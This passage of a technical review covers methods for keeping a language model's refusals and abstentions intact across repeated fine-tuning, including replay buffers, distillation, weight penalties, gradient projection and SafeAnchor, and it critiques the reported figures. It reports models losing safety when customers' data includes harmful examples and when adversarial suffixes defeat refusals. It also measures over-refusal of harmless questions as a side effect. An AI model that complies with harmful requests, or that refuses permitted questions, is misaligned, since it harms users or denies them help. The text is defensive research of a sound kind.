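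When the fine-tuning data included harmful examples, DER kept harmful compliance between 1.7% and 5.9% across the three tasks, compared with at least 76.7% for ordinary training. Compliance was 4.8% even when harmful examples made up 30% of the mathematics data. Fine-tuning services that cannot inspect everything their customers upload therefore have a particular reason to keep a replay buffer.

### How many examples, and which ones

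Even a small buffer can be effective. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca when they trained three base models. A few hundred, or about 3% of the data, made the models substantially safer without clearly reducing general ability. Larger numbers led the models to refuse harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones, such as how to kill weeds. Alssum and colleagues found that cutting DER's buffer from 250 examples to 50 raised harmful compliance only from 2.3% to 3.5%, even when the training data included harmful examples.

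The choice of examples also matters. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2025) sorted Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples into four types, according to whether the request was harmful and whether the response refused it. For each type, they trained Llama-2-7B on the Alpaca data plus 50 examples of that type. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. The original "safe" dataset also contained cautious answers to harmful requests, ordinary helpful answers and needless refusals of harmless questions.

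They then selected only refusals of harmful requests and drew equally from every category of harm. The table compares this with random selection, using the share of disguised harmful requests in SALAD-Bench that drew an unsafe reply:

| Examples added | Random | Refusals, spread over categories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
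| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Without safety examples, the rate was about 58%. Careful selection helped at every size, but adding more examples helped more, and 250 random examples did better than 150 selected ones. Selection is therefore most useful to a team that can use very few examples. A buffer of only refusals also has a drawback, because it doesn't show the model what it should still answer. Over-refusal on XSTest rose with the number of examples under every selection method that Pham and colleagues checked.

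These experiments started from base models or trained them only once, so they are better evidence of how much safety data it takes to teach refusals than of how much it takes to keep them through a long series of updates. In such a series, a model that makes three passes per update would train on each buffer example 60 times over 20 updates, and it could learn to refuse those particular prompts without retaining the general behaviour. Testing on prompts from other sources would reveal this, and replacing part of the buffer between updates may help prevent it.

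### When the original safety data is missing

A team without the original safety data might turn to public datasets, but these can do more harm than good. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, tested two of them and a third option, in which the model writes its own replay set:

1. They prompt the model to write requests on safety-related subjects, then have it answer them.
2. They remove requests that are near-duplicates, off the subject, or unusually predictable or garbled.
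3. A separate safety classifier flags unsafe answers, which make up less than 10% of the set, and these are rewritten as safe ones.

They made replay 10% of the training data and, where there were enough rewritten answers, drew half of the replay examples from those. They fine-tuned four models on each of five tasks separately, three times each. The table shows the average share of unsafe replies across four test sets:

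| Replay data | OLMo 2 7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| Aegis (public) | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| BeaverTails (public) | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
| Original safety data | 0.60% | – | – | – |
| Written by the model | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |

Replaying BeaverTails made three of the models much less safe than using no replay. Results from Pham and colleagues suggest that the dataset's answers were the cause. They kept the harmful requests but had GPT-4o mini rewrite every answer as a refusal, and the rewritten data protected Llama-2 better than the pairs labelled safe in the original dataset. Rewriting about 3,000 answers cost roughly 70 cents, so a team has little reason to use a public dataset's answers without reading them first.

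The self-written data did about as well as OLMo 2's original safety data, but this is a weak test, because OLMo 2 gave unsafe replies less than 1% of the time even without replay. Fang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that a synthetic set can stand in for the original. The divergence between the two sets splits into two parts:

divergence of the data = divergence of the prompts + average divergence of the responses

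They treat the response term as negligible because training taught the model to reproduce the original responses. Their results on Llama cast doubt on this. Replaying its unedited answers lowered unsafe replies only from 6.28% to 5.91%, and leaving out the unsafe answers lowered them only to 4.99%. Rewriting those answers lowered the rate to 0.58%. Most of the protection on Llama therefore came from correcting the model's mistakes, which is new safety training rather than just a repeat of the original training.

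The method therefore probably carries the same risk as any buffer of stored answers. Fang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so some of Llama's improvement may be excess caution. Task accuracy usually fell by less than a point, but Mistral lost 4 points on medical questions and 9 on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

When Fang and colleagues raised the share of this data from 10% to 30%, Llama's rate of unsafe replies to WildJailbreak rose from 0.86% to 8.07% after training on GSM8K. They suggest that too much replay data adds noise. The theoretical bound in their paper shrinks as the share grows, so it doesn't predict this increase. Alternatively, the supply of rewritten answers may have run out, leaving a larger share of answers that do little to protect refusals.

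Fang and colleagues tested only single updates. A team planning a series of updates also has to decide which checkpoint should generate the replay examples. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* (2024), which is about preserving skills, uses the base model to write the examples and the latest checkpoint to improve the answers. This would be risky for refusals, because a checkpoint that has begun to comply with harmful requests would add compliant answers to the examples replayed in the next update. It is safer to generate the whole set from the approved reference model before the first update.

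### A buffer for abstention

The replay buffer should include examples of abstention as well as refusal. Shen and colleagues found that before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B's internal activations clearly separated familiar facts from invented ones. After ordinary training on one set of invented facts, the activations no longer separated familiar facts from other invented material the model had never seen. The abstention examples should therefore include unanswerable questions that resemble the new facts, since the model is likely to start answering those.

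It also needs similar questions that the model can answer, or the model may learn to say "I don't know" to every question of that kind. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, included both kinds of question in the data they used to teach models about fictional future events. For a question about a new fact, training favoured the right answer over an invented answer or a needless abstention. For a question about something that doesn't exist, or an absurdly specific detail of something that does, it favoured abstaining over inventing an answer. For example, a team adding facts about a typhoon might pair a question about its wind speed, which the new data gives, with one about how many umbrellas it broke.

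There is some evidence against including answerable questions. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained Qwen3 models to match a frozen copy of themselves that had an extra instruction: answer if the question can be answered, and otherwise abstain. For Qwen3-4B, the results on 744 test questions were:

| Training questions | Abstains on unanswerable | Right on answerable | Abstains on answerable |
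|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| 1,120, mixed | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
| 672, all unanswerable | 83.4% | 89.1% | 1.2% |
| One unanswerable question | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

The single question was about the cost of a payphone call but omitted the initial rate, and the model trained on 320 of its own attempts at it. Adding the rate eliminated the gain, so the gain depended on the missing information. Mixing in answerable questions weakened the effect but also led to far fewer needless abstentions. Li and Gu attribute the weaker effect to the model and its instructed copy already agreeing on the answerable questions.

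This finding probably doesn't carry over to a buffer of stored answers. The instructed copy still answers the questions it can, which limits how far the model drifts towards abstaining. Stored refusals and "I don't know" answers come with no such limit, so a buffer of stored answers needs answerable counterparts more.

Questions whose answers the model might later learn need new labels as well. *R-Tuning* (2023) popularised building abstention data by testing the model on each question, then keeping the correct answer if the model gets it right and storing "I don't know" if it doesn't. Zhu and colleagues identified two problems with this. Very similar questions can receive opposite labels, which gives the model conflicting examples. Labels also go out of date during training, as the model learns to answer questions still marked "I don't know".

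Their remedy starts with a short trial run on questions the model already answers well. They discard any "unknown" question on which the model improves during the trial. From the rest, they keep the known questions it is most certain about and the unknown ones it is least certain about. On MMLU, the results for Llama-3-8B were:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 33.1% | about 0% |
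| Simple labels | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% |
| Filtered labels | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% |

Zhu and colleagues designed their filtering to reduce needless abstention, but it lowered the share of right answers by more than 10 points while removing more than half of the remaining wrong ones. The answer in four out of five of their training examples was "I don't know", which may be too many for a team that wants to preserve the model's current balance between answering and abstaining.

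In an update stream, new training data makes some of the buffer's labels out of date. For example, the pump manufacturer's third update teaches the model the answers to 60 questions it used to decline. If those questions are still in the buffer, the update trains the model both to answer them and to say it doesn't know the answers. Saved logits cause the same conflict because they come from the old model, which didn't know the answers. Before the update, the team should search the new training data for answers to buffer questions and remove the questions it finds answers to. Afterwards, it can relabel the rest and, for any question the model has learned to answer, store the correct answer with logits from the new checkpoint. Questions that nobody could answer, such as the payphone problem, don't need to be checked or relabelled.

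A team that wants to preserve both refusals and abstention should be careful about training on them one after the other. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that teaching refusals first and abstention second substantially reduced general ability and correct answers, while the reverse order preserved both. Mixing the two kinds of example in one replay buffer would avoid choosing an order, but the team would still need to test whether the refusal examples make the model decline more answerable questions and whether the abstention examples make it decline more harmless ones.

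## Distilling from the earlier model without stored safety data

A team with no stored refusals to replay can still use distillation, in which the model being trained (the student) learns to match the earlier model (the teacher). Some methods compare the two models on the new task's prompts, and others compare them on replies the student writes. One such method kept harmful compliance below 5% after a single update, while a similar-looking penalty barely helped over four updates.

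### Matching hidden states on task prompts

Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem proposed learning without forgetting (LwF) in 2017. Their version matches the old network's predictions on the new task's inputs. Alssum and colleagues match the last hidden state instead, the vector of activations that a language model converts into scores for the next token. Their training objective is:

L = task cross-entropy + β × ‖h(x) − h_old(x)‖²

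Here x is a prompt from the new task, h(x) is the student's last hidden state, h_old(x) is the teacher's, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

This objective contains no harmful prompts, yet harmful compliance after training on mathematics was 2.7%, compared with 66.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. A simplified network with one layer, h = Wx, shows how this can happen. Training on the task prompts changes W by ΔW, and under gradient descent each row of ΔW is a linear combination of the task inputs. Any harmful input is the sum of a part that is also a linear combination of the task inputs and a part orthogonal to all of them. ΔW has no effect on the orthogonal part, and the penalty keeps its effect on the other part small, so the layer's output for the harmful input barely changes. Real networks have many layers and follow this only loosely.

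The position of the comparison may also matter. In the formula, h depends only on the prompt, so the penalty seems to hold the model's state steady just before the reply begins. Cao and colleagues found that, at that point, models with weakened refusals no longer separated harmful requests from harmless ones.

The same vector also determines what the model writes next, so the penalty interferes with learning the new task. Mistral-7B scored 36.6 in mathematics with LwF, compared with 49.8 with ordinary training and 48.2 with replay using stored logits (DER). Its harmful compliance rate was 12.5% with LwF and 7.1% with DER.

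When 10% of the training data was harmful, the Llama-2 models trained with LwF refused 1.4% to 3.0% of harmless prompts, far fewer than those trained with DER. For the mathematics task, d′ works out to about 3.8 for LwF and 3.1 for DER, so LwF separated harmful from harmless prompts better and did not just apply a more permissive threshold.

Alssum and colleagues report exactly the same harmful compliance rates for LwF with 10% harmful data as with clean data on all three tasks (2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3%). All the other methods they tested in both settings did worse with the harmful data. An exact match on three tasks is unlikely, so one set of LwF figures may be a copying error.

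LwF does much worse when more of the data is harmful. Its harmful compliance rate reached 55.6% when 20% of the mathematics data was harmful and 59.9% at 30%, while DER's stayed below 5%. Alssum and colleagues suggest that distillation is hard to optimise when the student's data differs greatly from the teacher's. A simpler explanation is that each harmful example directly trains the model to comply, and LwF has no stored refusals to counteract it. Either way, a fine-tuning service that can't inspect its customers' data shouldn't rely on LwF alone.

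### Why a KL penalty did so little

Bach and colleagues tried a penalty on the KL divergence between the student's output probabilities and those of the original aligned model. They used it throughout their four-task stream, without any safety data:

| Model and test | Ordinary training | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvBench | 36.7% | 33.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 44.2% | 43.6% |
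| Qwen3-4B, AdvBench | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 27.8% | 27.7% |

Even the three-point improvement on Qwen2.5 is small compared with the standard deviation of more than 13 points. The penalty also made training take 42% longer.

Both penalties rely on new-task data, so using task inputs can't by itself explain the different results. But the tasks differ, since Bach and colleagues trained on four in sequence, starting with everyday instructions, while Alssum and colleagues trained on one.

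The difference in layer is more interesting. KL divergence gives little weight to improbable words, and the opening words of a refusal are very improbable on a mathematics problem. Suppose the original model gives them a probability of 0.1% and the update lowers this to 0.001%. The KL divergence rises by less than 0.004, but the model's score for those words falls by about 4.6 relative to the others. A squared penalty on hidden states can penalize a shift like this because it applies to any change in the vector, whether or not the change affects the likely next words. This might explain the gap, but no experiment has isolated this effect.

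The strength of the penalties is harder to judge because neither paper reports the weight it used. On Qwen2.5, the KL penalty was strong enough to protect mathematical skill, though not refusals. After the medical update, the mathematics score was 70.8 with the penalty and 55.3 without it. On Llama, the score was 15.1 with the penalty and 15.0 without it, so the penalty may have been too weak there.

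Bach and colleagues also used twice the learning rate of Alssum and colleagues and, by the usual convention, a LoRA scaling constant of 2 rather than 0.5. With this many differences, the two results don't show that hidden states are a better target than probabilities. A team could test this by running both penalties on its own model at several strengths, with the same data and settings. Until then, it should not assume that a KL penalty on task data protects refusals.

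### Rewriting the training answers

Another approach changes the training data but keeps the objective the same. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model rewrite each training answer in its own words before fine-tuning. They prompted it with the task and the original answer, and told it to use that answer as a guide. For mathematics, they kept the original answer if the rewritten one reached a different final result.

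They tested this on Llama-2-7b-chat, which fulfilled 0.2% of AdvBench's harmful requests before training, or 11.2% when an adversarial suffix (a string of text designed to defeat refusals) followed the request. The table shows harmful compliance after one update:

| Training data | Plain requests, original answers | Plain requests, rewritten | With suffix, original answers | With suffix, rewritten |
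|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 18.3% | 3.7% | 73.5% | 27.3% |
| Alpaca | 13.5% | 3.9% | 47.3% | 13.9% |
| School mathematics | 17.9% | 12.9% | 45.2% | 34.4% |
| Code | 3.3% | 2.1% | 16.4% | 11.4% |

Rewriting the answers removed most of the damage from fine-tuning on everyday instructions but less than a third of the damage from fine-tuning on mathematics. It did little harm to task performance. The mathematics score was 34.4 with rewritten answers compared with 31.9 with the originals, and the coding score was 18.3 compared with 18.9.

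Part of the safety gain may come from how Yang and colleagues identified refusals. They looked for set phrases, which a model trained on its own wording is more likely to keep using. They also didn't measure over-refusal. Still, rewriting needs only the model and the new data, so it is easy to try.

Training on replies generated by the earlier model has a limit over many rounds of fine-tuning, because even a model's own outputs can change it. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own replies. The model's score on IF-eval, a test of following instructions, fell at every practical learning rate. The paper suggests this happens because a finite batch never matches the model's probabilities exactly, so each step changes the model slightly. After enough steps, the stored replies are no longer typical of the model being trained on them.

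### Grading the student's own replies

On-policy distillation avoids stale replies by having the student write new ones throughout training:

1. The student replies to a prompt.
2. The teacher computes the probability it would have given each token of that reply, in the same context.
3. Each token receives a penalty equal to log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability).
4. Training makes tokens with a high penalty less likely and tokens with a negative penalty more likely.

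Suppose an update has weakened refusals, and the student now begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Sorry" 30% of the time. The teacher would begin with "Sure" 1% of the time and "Sorry" 95% of the time. The penalty is ln(0.60/0.01), or about 4.1, for "Sure" and ln(0.30/0.95), or about −1.2, for "Sorry". Training therefore shifts the student back towards refusing.

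The correction may be concentrated in those opening words. In an example from Thinking Machines, the teacher's probabilities penalised the words that led a student into a mistake but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text. Similarly, if a teacher's refusal training affects only the first few tokens of a reply, the teacher may give high probability to the rest of a reply that has begun to comply.

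Thinking Machines used the method to repair a model after an update. They trained Qwen3-8B on their internal company documents and then distilled from the original Qwen3-8B on general chat prompts:

| Model | Questions about the documents | IF-eval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70:30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

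Distillation recovered four of the six lost points of instruction following without losing any knowledge. Thinking Machines propose alternating between learning from new data and distilling to recover old behaviour. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) calls this arrangement the "earlier teacher" and notes that the training of GLM-5, a large language model, addresses the same problem between stages of reinforcement learning.

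This experiment didn't test refusals. To restore them, a team would probably need to include harmful requests among the prompts, but it wouldn't need written answers to them. It could therefore use the requests from public datasets such as BeaverTails and leave out the answers, which made models less safe. The team should keep these requests separate from its test prompts.

The teacher can also help the student learn the new task. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used one model as both teacher and student. Only the teacher's prompt includes a worked example of the right answer. The student replies, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. They call this self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a name Yang and colleagues used for a different method, rewriting answers.

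On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the problems without a worked example in its prompt and all of them with one. The prompted model was also closer to the original than a conventionally fine-tuned model was (KL divergence of 0.68 versus 1.26). When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on science, tool use and medicine in sequence, it kept each skill while learning the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model lost earlier skills as soon as training moved to the next one.

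The method takes about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It also needs a model that can learn well from an example in its prompt. On science questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better with 7 billion parameters and seven with 14 billion.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested general abilities but not refusals, and one detail of their method is a reason to test refusals too. Students sometimes copied phrases that made sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text...". The researchers fixed this by ignoring the loss on the first few tokens, but this also removed the teacher's influence on the part of the reply where refusals usually begin.

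Other results conflict on how much this kind of training makes a model forget. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which gives the teacher extra information such as feedback on the student's attempt, reports a better balance between learning to code and keeping general abilities than GRPO. But *Denser ≠ Better* found that the same method caused much more forgetting than GRPO when training continued over several tasks. The model's replies and weights both drifted further, and formatting quirks grew as student and teacher reinforced each other. Training on the student's own replies is evidently not enough to prevent forgetting if the teacher is drifting too.

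### Which earlier model should teach

A team that fine-tunes a model repeatedly has to choose whether to distill from the previous checkpoint, the original model or something in between. Distilling from the previous checkpoint passes on any damage it has accumulated, as would using it to generate the replay examples.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared three teachers for learning a new task. A frozen copy of the original model gave stable training but worse results, because it didn't improve along with the student. Using the current student as its own teacher made training diverge. A moving average of the student's weights, the same kind of average that Kim and colleagues used, worked best.

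That average smooths out sudden changes, but over a long stream of updates it drifts away from the approved model along with the student. If the student supplies 1% of the average at each step, the original weights make up less than 1% of the teacher after 500 steps. The teacher that works best for learning a new skill may therefore work poorly for preserving refusals.

Distilling from the original model has the opposite problem, since it works against changes the team wants. It would train the pump manufacturer's current model to say "I don't know" to questions that model has since learned to answer, as the saved logits in an old replay buffer would. It would also bring back refusals that a new policy had dropped.

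Using prompts unrelated to the new material can avoid much of this. In Thinking Machines' experiment, the original model had little knowledge of the company documents, yet distilling from it did not erase the new knowledge, probably because the chat prompts weren't about the documents. Another option is to put the new material in the teacher's prompt. When Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model about natural disasters that happened in 2025, students answered 89% of questions fully correctly if the teacher had both the article and the answer, and 75% if it had only the article.

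A team can therefore use different teachers for different prompts:

| Prompts | Teacher |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them | The approved reference model |
| Requests affected by a change of policy | None, until the team has approved a model that follows the new policy |
| Questions about newly taught facts | A recent model with the facts in its prompt |
| Questions that nobody can answer | The approved reference model, if it abstains reliably |

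This division follows from the problems above, but it is untested as a whole. Its success would also depend on whether the reference model is good enough to copy.

### Tests of abstention and calibration

None of these experiments measured whether distillation preserves abstention through later capability updates. In the closest work, by Li and Gu, models learned abstention from an instructed copy of themselves. The results show that on-policy distillation can transfer abstention, but Li and Gu trained only once, so it is unclear whether the behaviour would survive a later update.

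A direct test of calibration gave poor results. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, point out that a teacher with the answer in its prompt has good reason to be confident, but a student without the answer does not. For example, a student might solve 40% of a certain kind of problem, while its teacher, given a worked solution to each, solves nearly all of them and reports confidence near 100%. Distillation trains the student to report the same confidence without the solutions.

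Zhang and colleagues propose a correction. The student attempts each training question several times, and its success rate replaces the confidence stated in both the student's reply and the teacher's prompt. If three of eight attempts are right, the target is 0.375. The rest of the distillation stays the same. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error (ECE) |
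|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 89.7% | 0.587 |
| Self-distillation (SDFT) | 49.1% | 97.2% | 0.486 |
| With corrected confidence | 50.0% | 38.2% | 0.266 |

Zhang and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that self-distillation makes overconfidence worse. Confidence rose, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them narrowed from 58.7 to 48.1 points. The clearest harm was on tool use, where confidence was close to 100% for nearly every answer. The chance that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085, so the confidence scores were almost no help in deciding which answers to check.

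Zhang and colleagues also trained the model on tool use and then on science. After both stages, the self-distilled model had a calibration error of 0.513 on science questions, compared with 0.126 for the corrected version. They call this "calibration forgetting", although the original model was already poorly calibrated, so there was little calibration to lose. Still, the result shows that a method designed to preserve skills can leave a model very poorly calibrated after two updates, and that the correction still works when training continues. The correction requires a way to check answers and about eight attempts per question.

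An earlier model without extra information in its prompt wouldn't have this problem, but its confidence could be out of date. If updates raise a model's accuracy on coding questions from 40% to 70%, a perfectly calibrated original would still teach it to report 40% confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of models that carry out multi-step tasks, warns that a student may not inherit its teacher's calibration. It found no test of whether on-policy distillation narrows the calibration gap between student and teacher on such tasks. A team that distils should therefore measure confidence against the student's own accuracy at every checkpoint and, if it trains confidence, use the student's own success rate as the target.

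## Restricting which weights can change

Distillation constrains a model's behaviour but not its weights. A team can also restrict how the weights change, hoping that this preserves the behaviour. The mildest methods penalize changes to important weights, stricter ones block changes in certain directions, and the strictest confine new learning to separate weights. SafeAnchor has the best reported results over a series of updates, but its scores are hard to reconcile with other measurements.

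### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises the squared change in each weight, multiplied by λ/2 and by the weight's importance, Fᵢ. To estimate Fᵢ, the team runs the approved model on safety examples and computes how steeply the log-probability of each correct response changes with weight i. The average square of that slope is Fᵢ, also called the Fisher information.

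Suppose the new task pulls on two weights, each with a force of 1, and λ is also 1. Each weight stops where the penalty pulls back just as hard, at a distance of 1/Fᵢ from its starting value. A weight with an importance of 100 moves by 0.01, and one with an importance of 0.1 moves by 10.

EWC penalizes changes to each weight separately, although the effects of those changes combine. Suppose two weights each have an importance of 1 and their cross-term is 0.9, so moving them in the same direction does extra damage. Raising both by 1 does ½(1 + 1 + 1.8) = 1.9 units of damage, while raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 does ½(1 + 1 − 1.8) = 0.1. EWC's penalty is 1 in both cases because it leaves out the cross-term.

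In the single-update tests by Alssum and colleagues, EWC left harmful compliance at 44.8% after mathematics training, and it cut the coding score by more than half compared with ordinary training on code. A single value of λ may have been too weak for mathematics and too strong for code. If so, a team would have to tune λ for each update.

In Bach and colleagues' four-task stream, EWC cut average harmful compliance on Qwen2.5-7B from 36.7% to 17.4%. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the AdvBench rate from 44.2% to 40.2% but raised the HarmBench rate from 27.8% to 31.0%. Both Llama differences are smaller than the reported standard deviations, and the paper's text describes the AdvBench result as a worsening even though the rate fell. Bach and colleagues describe EWC as protecting the weights that matter for tasks. If they estimated importance from earlier tasks and not from refusals, the penalty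 did not reflect which weights refusals depend on.

When a model is fine-tuned repeatedly, the team must also choose whether to measure weight changes from the previous checkpoint or from the reference model. The trade-off is the same as in choosing a teacher for distillation.

### Removing the conflicting part of each step

A-GEM, the simplified version of gradient episodic memory, checks the direction of each training step. It computes one gradient on the new examples, g_task, and another on a batch of stored safety examples, g_safe. If their dot product is negative, a step that helps the task would raise the safety loss, so A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

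g = g_task − (g_task · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe

Take a model with two weights, where g_task is (3, −4) and g_safe is (1, 2). The dot product is 3 − 8 = −5, and ‖g_safe‖² is 5, so the formula adds one copy of g_safe to g_task. The result is (4, −2), which is at right angles to g_safe. Training moves the weights against the gradient, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimated effects are:

| Step | Change in weights | Change in task loss | Change in safety loss |
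|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (−0.3, +0.4) | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| A-GEM | (−0.4, +0.2) | −2.0 | 0 |

To first order, which treats each loss as linear, the projected A-GEM step makes a fifth less progress on the task and leaves the safety loss unchanged. If the safety loss curves upward with a second derivative of 2 in each direction, the step raises it by ½ × 2 × (0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.2. Halving the learning rate cuts this increase to a quarter, but training then needs about twice as many steps, so the total increase only halves. Alssum and colleagues write that A-GEM ensures the loss on the stored examples does not increase, which is true only to first order.

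A-GEM also protects only the average loss. In this example, g_safe could be the average of two gradients, (4, 1) from a refusal about fraud and (−2, 3) from a refusal about weapons. The A-GEM step would then lower the loss on the fraud example by 1.4 and raise it on the weapons example by 1.4.

The optimiser can also undo the protection. Adam, which most language model training uses, rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size. On the first step, it turns (4, −2) into (1, −1), which is no longer at right angles to (1, 2), so the safety loss rises. A team using Adam should therefore project the final step, not just the gradient.

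In Alssum and colleagues' tests, A-GEM worked about as well as replay on clean data. But when 10% of the training data was harmful, harmful compliance under A-GEM rose to between 6.8% and 16.6%, well above the rates for replay with stored logits. A-GEM never trains on its stored refusals, so it should be less likely than replay to make a model overcautious, but the study did not measure its over-refusal.

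The same technique can protect skills while a team retrains refusals. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) finds a small set of directions that matter for general ability and keeps safety training from changing the weights in those directions. The paper lists its reliance on a first-order approximation and its need for varied reference data among its limitations.

### How SafeAnchor works

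Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, combine projection with testing and replay, and designed the combination for a series of updates. It has six steps:

1. Take 500 safety examples, including both refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. In each layer, find the directions in the adapter's weights that most affect the probability of these responses, and keep enough to account for 90% of the total effect. This takes about 8 directions, out of 131,072 in a typical set of adapter weights.
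2. During training, remove the part of every task gradient that lies in those directions. In layers that matter less for safety, put some of it back.
3. Add a KL penalty that keeps the model's outputs on the safety prompts close to those of the previous checkpoint.
4. After the update, count refusals on 200 HarmBench prompts, using Llama Guard as the judge.
5. If refusals have fallen more than 5% below their original level, train for 200 steps on a mixture of safety examples and task data. Repeat this once if necessary.
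6. Find the safety directions again and merge them with the old ones.

Guo, Wu and Yiu trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects in sequence, with 5,000 examples of each. Their safety score averages three tests, and higher is better:

| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety data in each update | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
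| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeGrad removes the part of the task gradient that conflicts with safety, much as A-GEM does, and it lost about seven points per update. That suggests removing a single conflicting gradient is not enough over repeated updates. SafeAnchor lost about two points per update. If that rate continued for 20 updates, its score would fall by 39 points, to about 52.

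Tests of the separate parts, over the first three subjects, suggest that projection does most of the work:

| Version | Safety score | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Strict projection | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Relaxed projection | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Relaxed, with KL penalty | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| All parts | 85.2 | 61.4 |
| All parts, without finding directions again | 80.1 | 61.0 |

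Relaxing the projection should help the tasks at some cost to safety, yet both scores rose. Guo, Wu and Yiu do not explain this.

The last row shows the value of finding the safety directions again after each update. One reason may be that LoRA starts with B at zero in the correction BA, so small changes to A have no effect at first. The initial safety directions therefore lie entirely in B, and A is unrestricted until the team finds the directions again.

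The whole procedure takes about 1.3 times as long as ordinary LoRA training. Guo, Wu and Yiu did not measure over-refusal, so some of the gain may come from the model refusing too much.

### Do the scores add up?

The safety score is:

(HarmBench refusal rate + TruthfulQA score + 100 − BBQ bias score) / 3

BBQ tests social bias. For the score to be 91.4, the three parts must add up to 274.2. Even if the model refused every harmful prompt and showed no bias, its TruthfulQA score would have to be 74.2.

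That is well above the figure of about 57% that Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 gives for the 7-billion-parameter chat model, counting answers that are both truthful and informative. With a TruthfulQA score of 57, the safety score could not exceed 85.7. Bach and colleagues report averages between 37.8% and 50.2% for three newer models after fine-tuning. However, TruthfulQA has several scoring methods, and one that ignores informativeness gives credit for evasive answers. Guo, Wu and Yiu may have used a more generous method, but they describe their measure only as a "truthfulness score".

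Their starting score of 88.7 for Mistral-7B-Instruct raises a similar problem. The Mistral model that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested fulfilled 52.1% of HarmBench requests, so it refused at most 47.9%. At that refusal rate, the highest possible score is 82.6, even with perfect results on the other two parts. Differences in model version, prompts or judge might explain the gap.

The lowest score, 24.9 for ordinary LoRA, is also puzzling. Its three parts must add up to 74.7. Suppose the model scored 37.8 on TruthfulQA, the lowest average in Bach and colleagues' results, and refused 20% of harmful requests, which Guo, Wu and Yiu describe as roughly the minimum. Its bias score would then have to be about 83 out of 100.

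The rule for triggering replay doesn't fit the results either. According to the method, replay begins when the refusal rate falls more than 5%. But the paper's appendix sets the trigger at 86.83, which is 95% of the three-part safety score, and reports that every repair brought the model back above it. Every run should then have finished the third update above 86.83, but the average was 85.2.

If replay did depend on refusals alone, the three-part score would not show where the damage was. The sum of the parts fell by 18.6 points between the start and the third update. Refusals could account for at most five of those points, so at least 13.6 would have come from truthfulness and bias, which the rule does not monitor.

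The ranking of methods may still be right, since the same error could affect every row. Guo, Wu and Yiu point to a public repository with their materials, so a team could rerun the comparison, report the three parts separately and add a test of over-refusal. Until someone does, the figures justify trying the method but not relying on it.

### Giving new learning its own weights

O-LoRA gives each update a new adapter and keeps its directions at right angles to those of earlier adapters. This protects the skills those adapters hold. It includes no information about refusals, and the first update has no earlier adapter to avoid. Even so, it reduced harmful compliance substantially in Bach and colleagues' tests:

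| Model and test | Ordinary training | EWC | O-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvBench | 36.7% | 17.4% | 16.5% |
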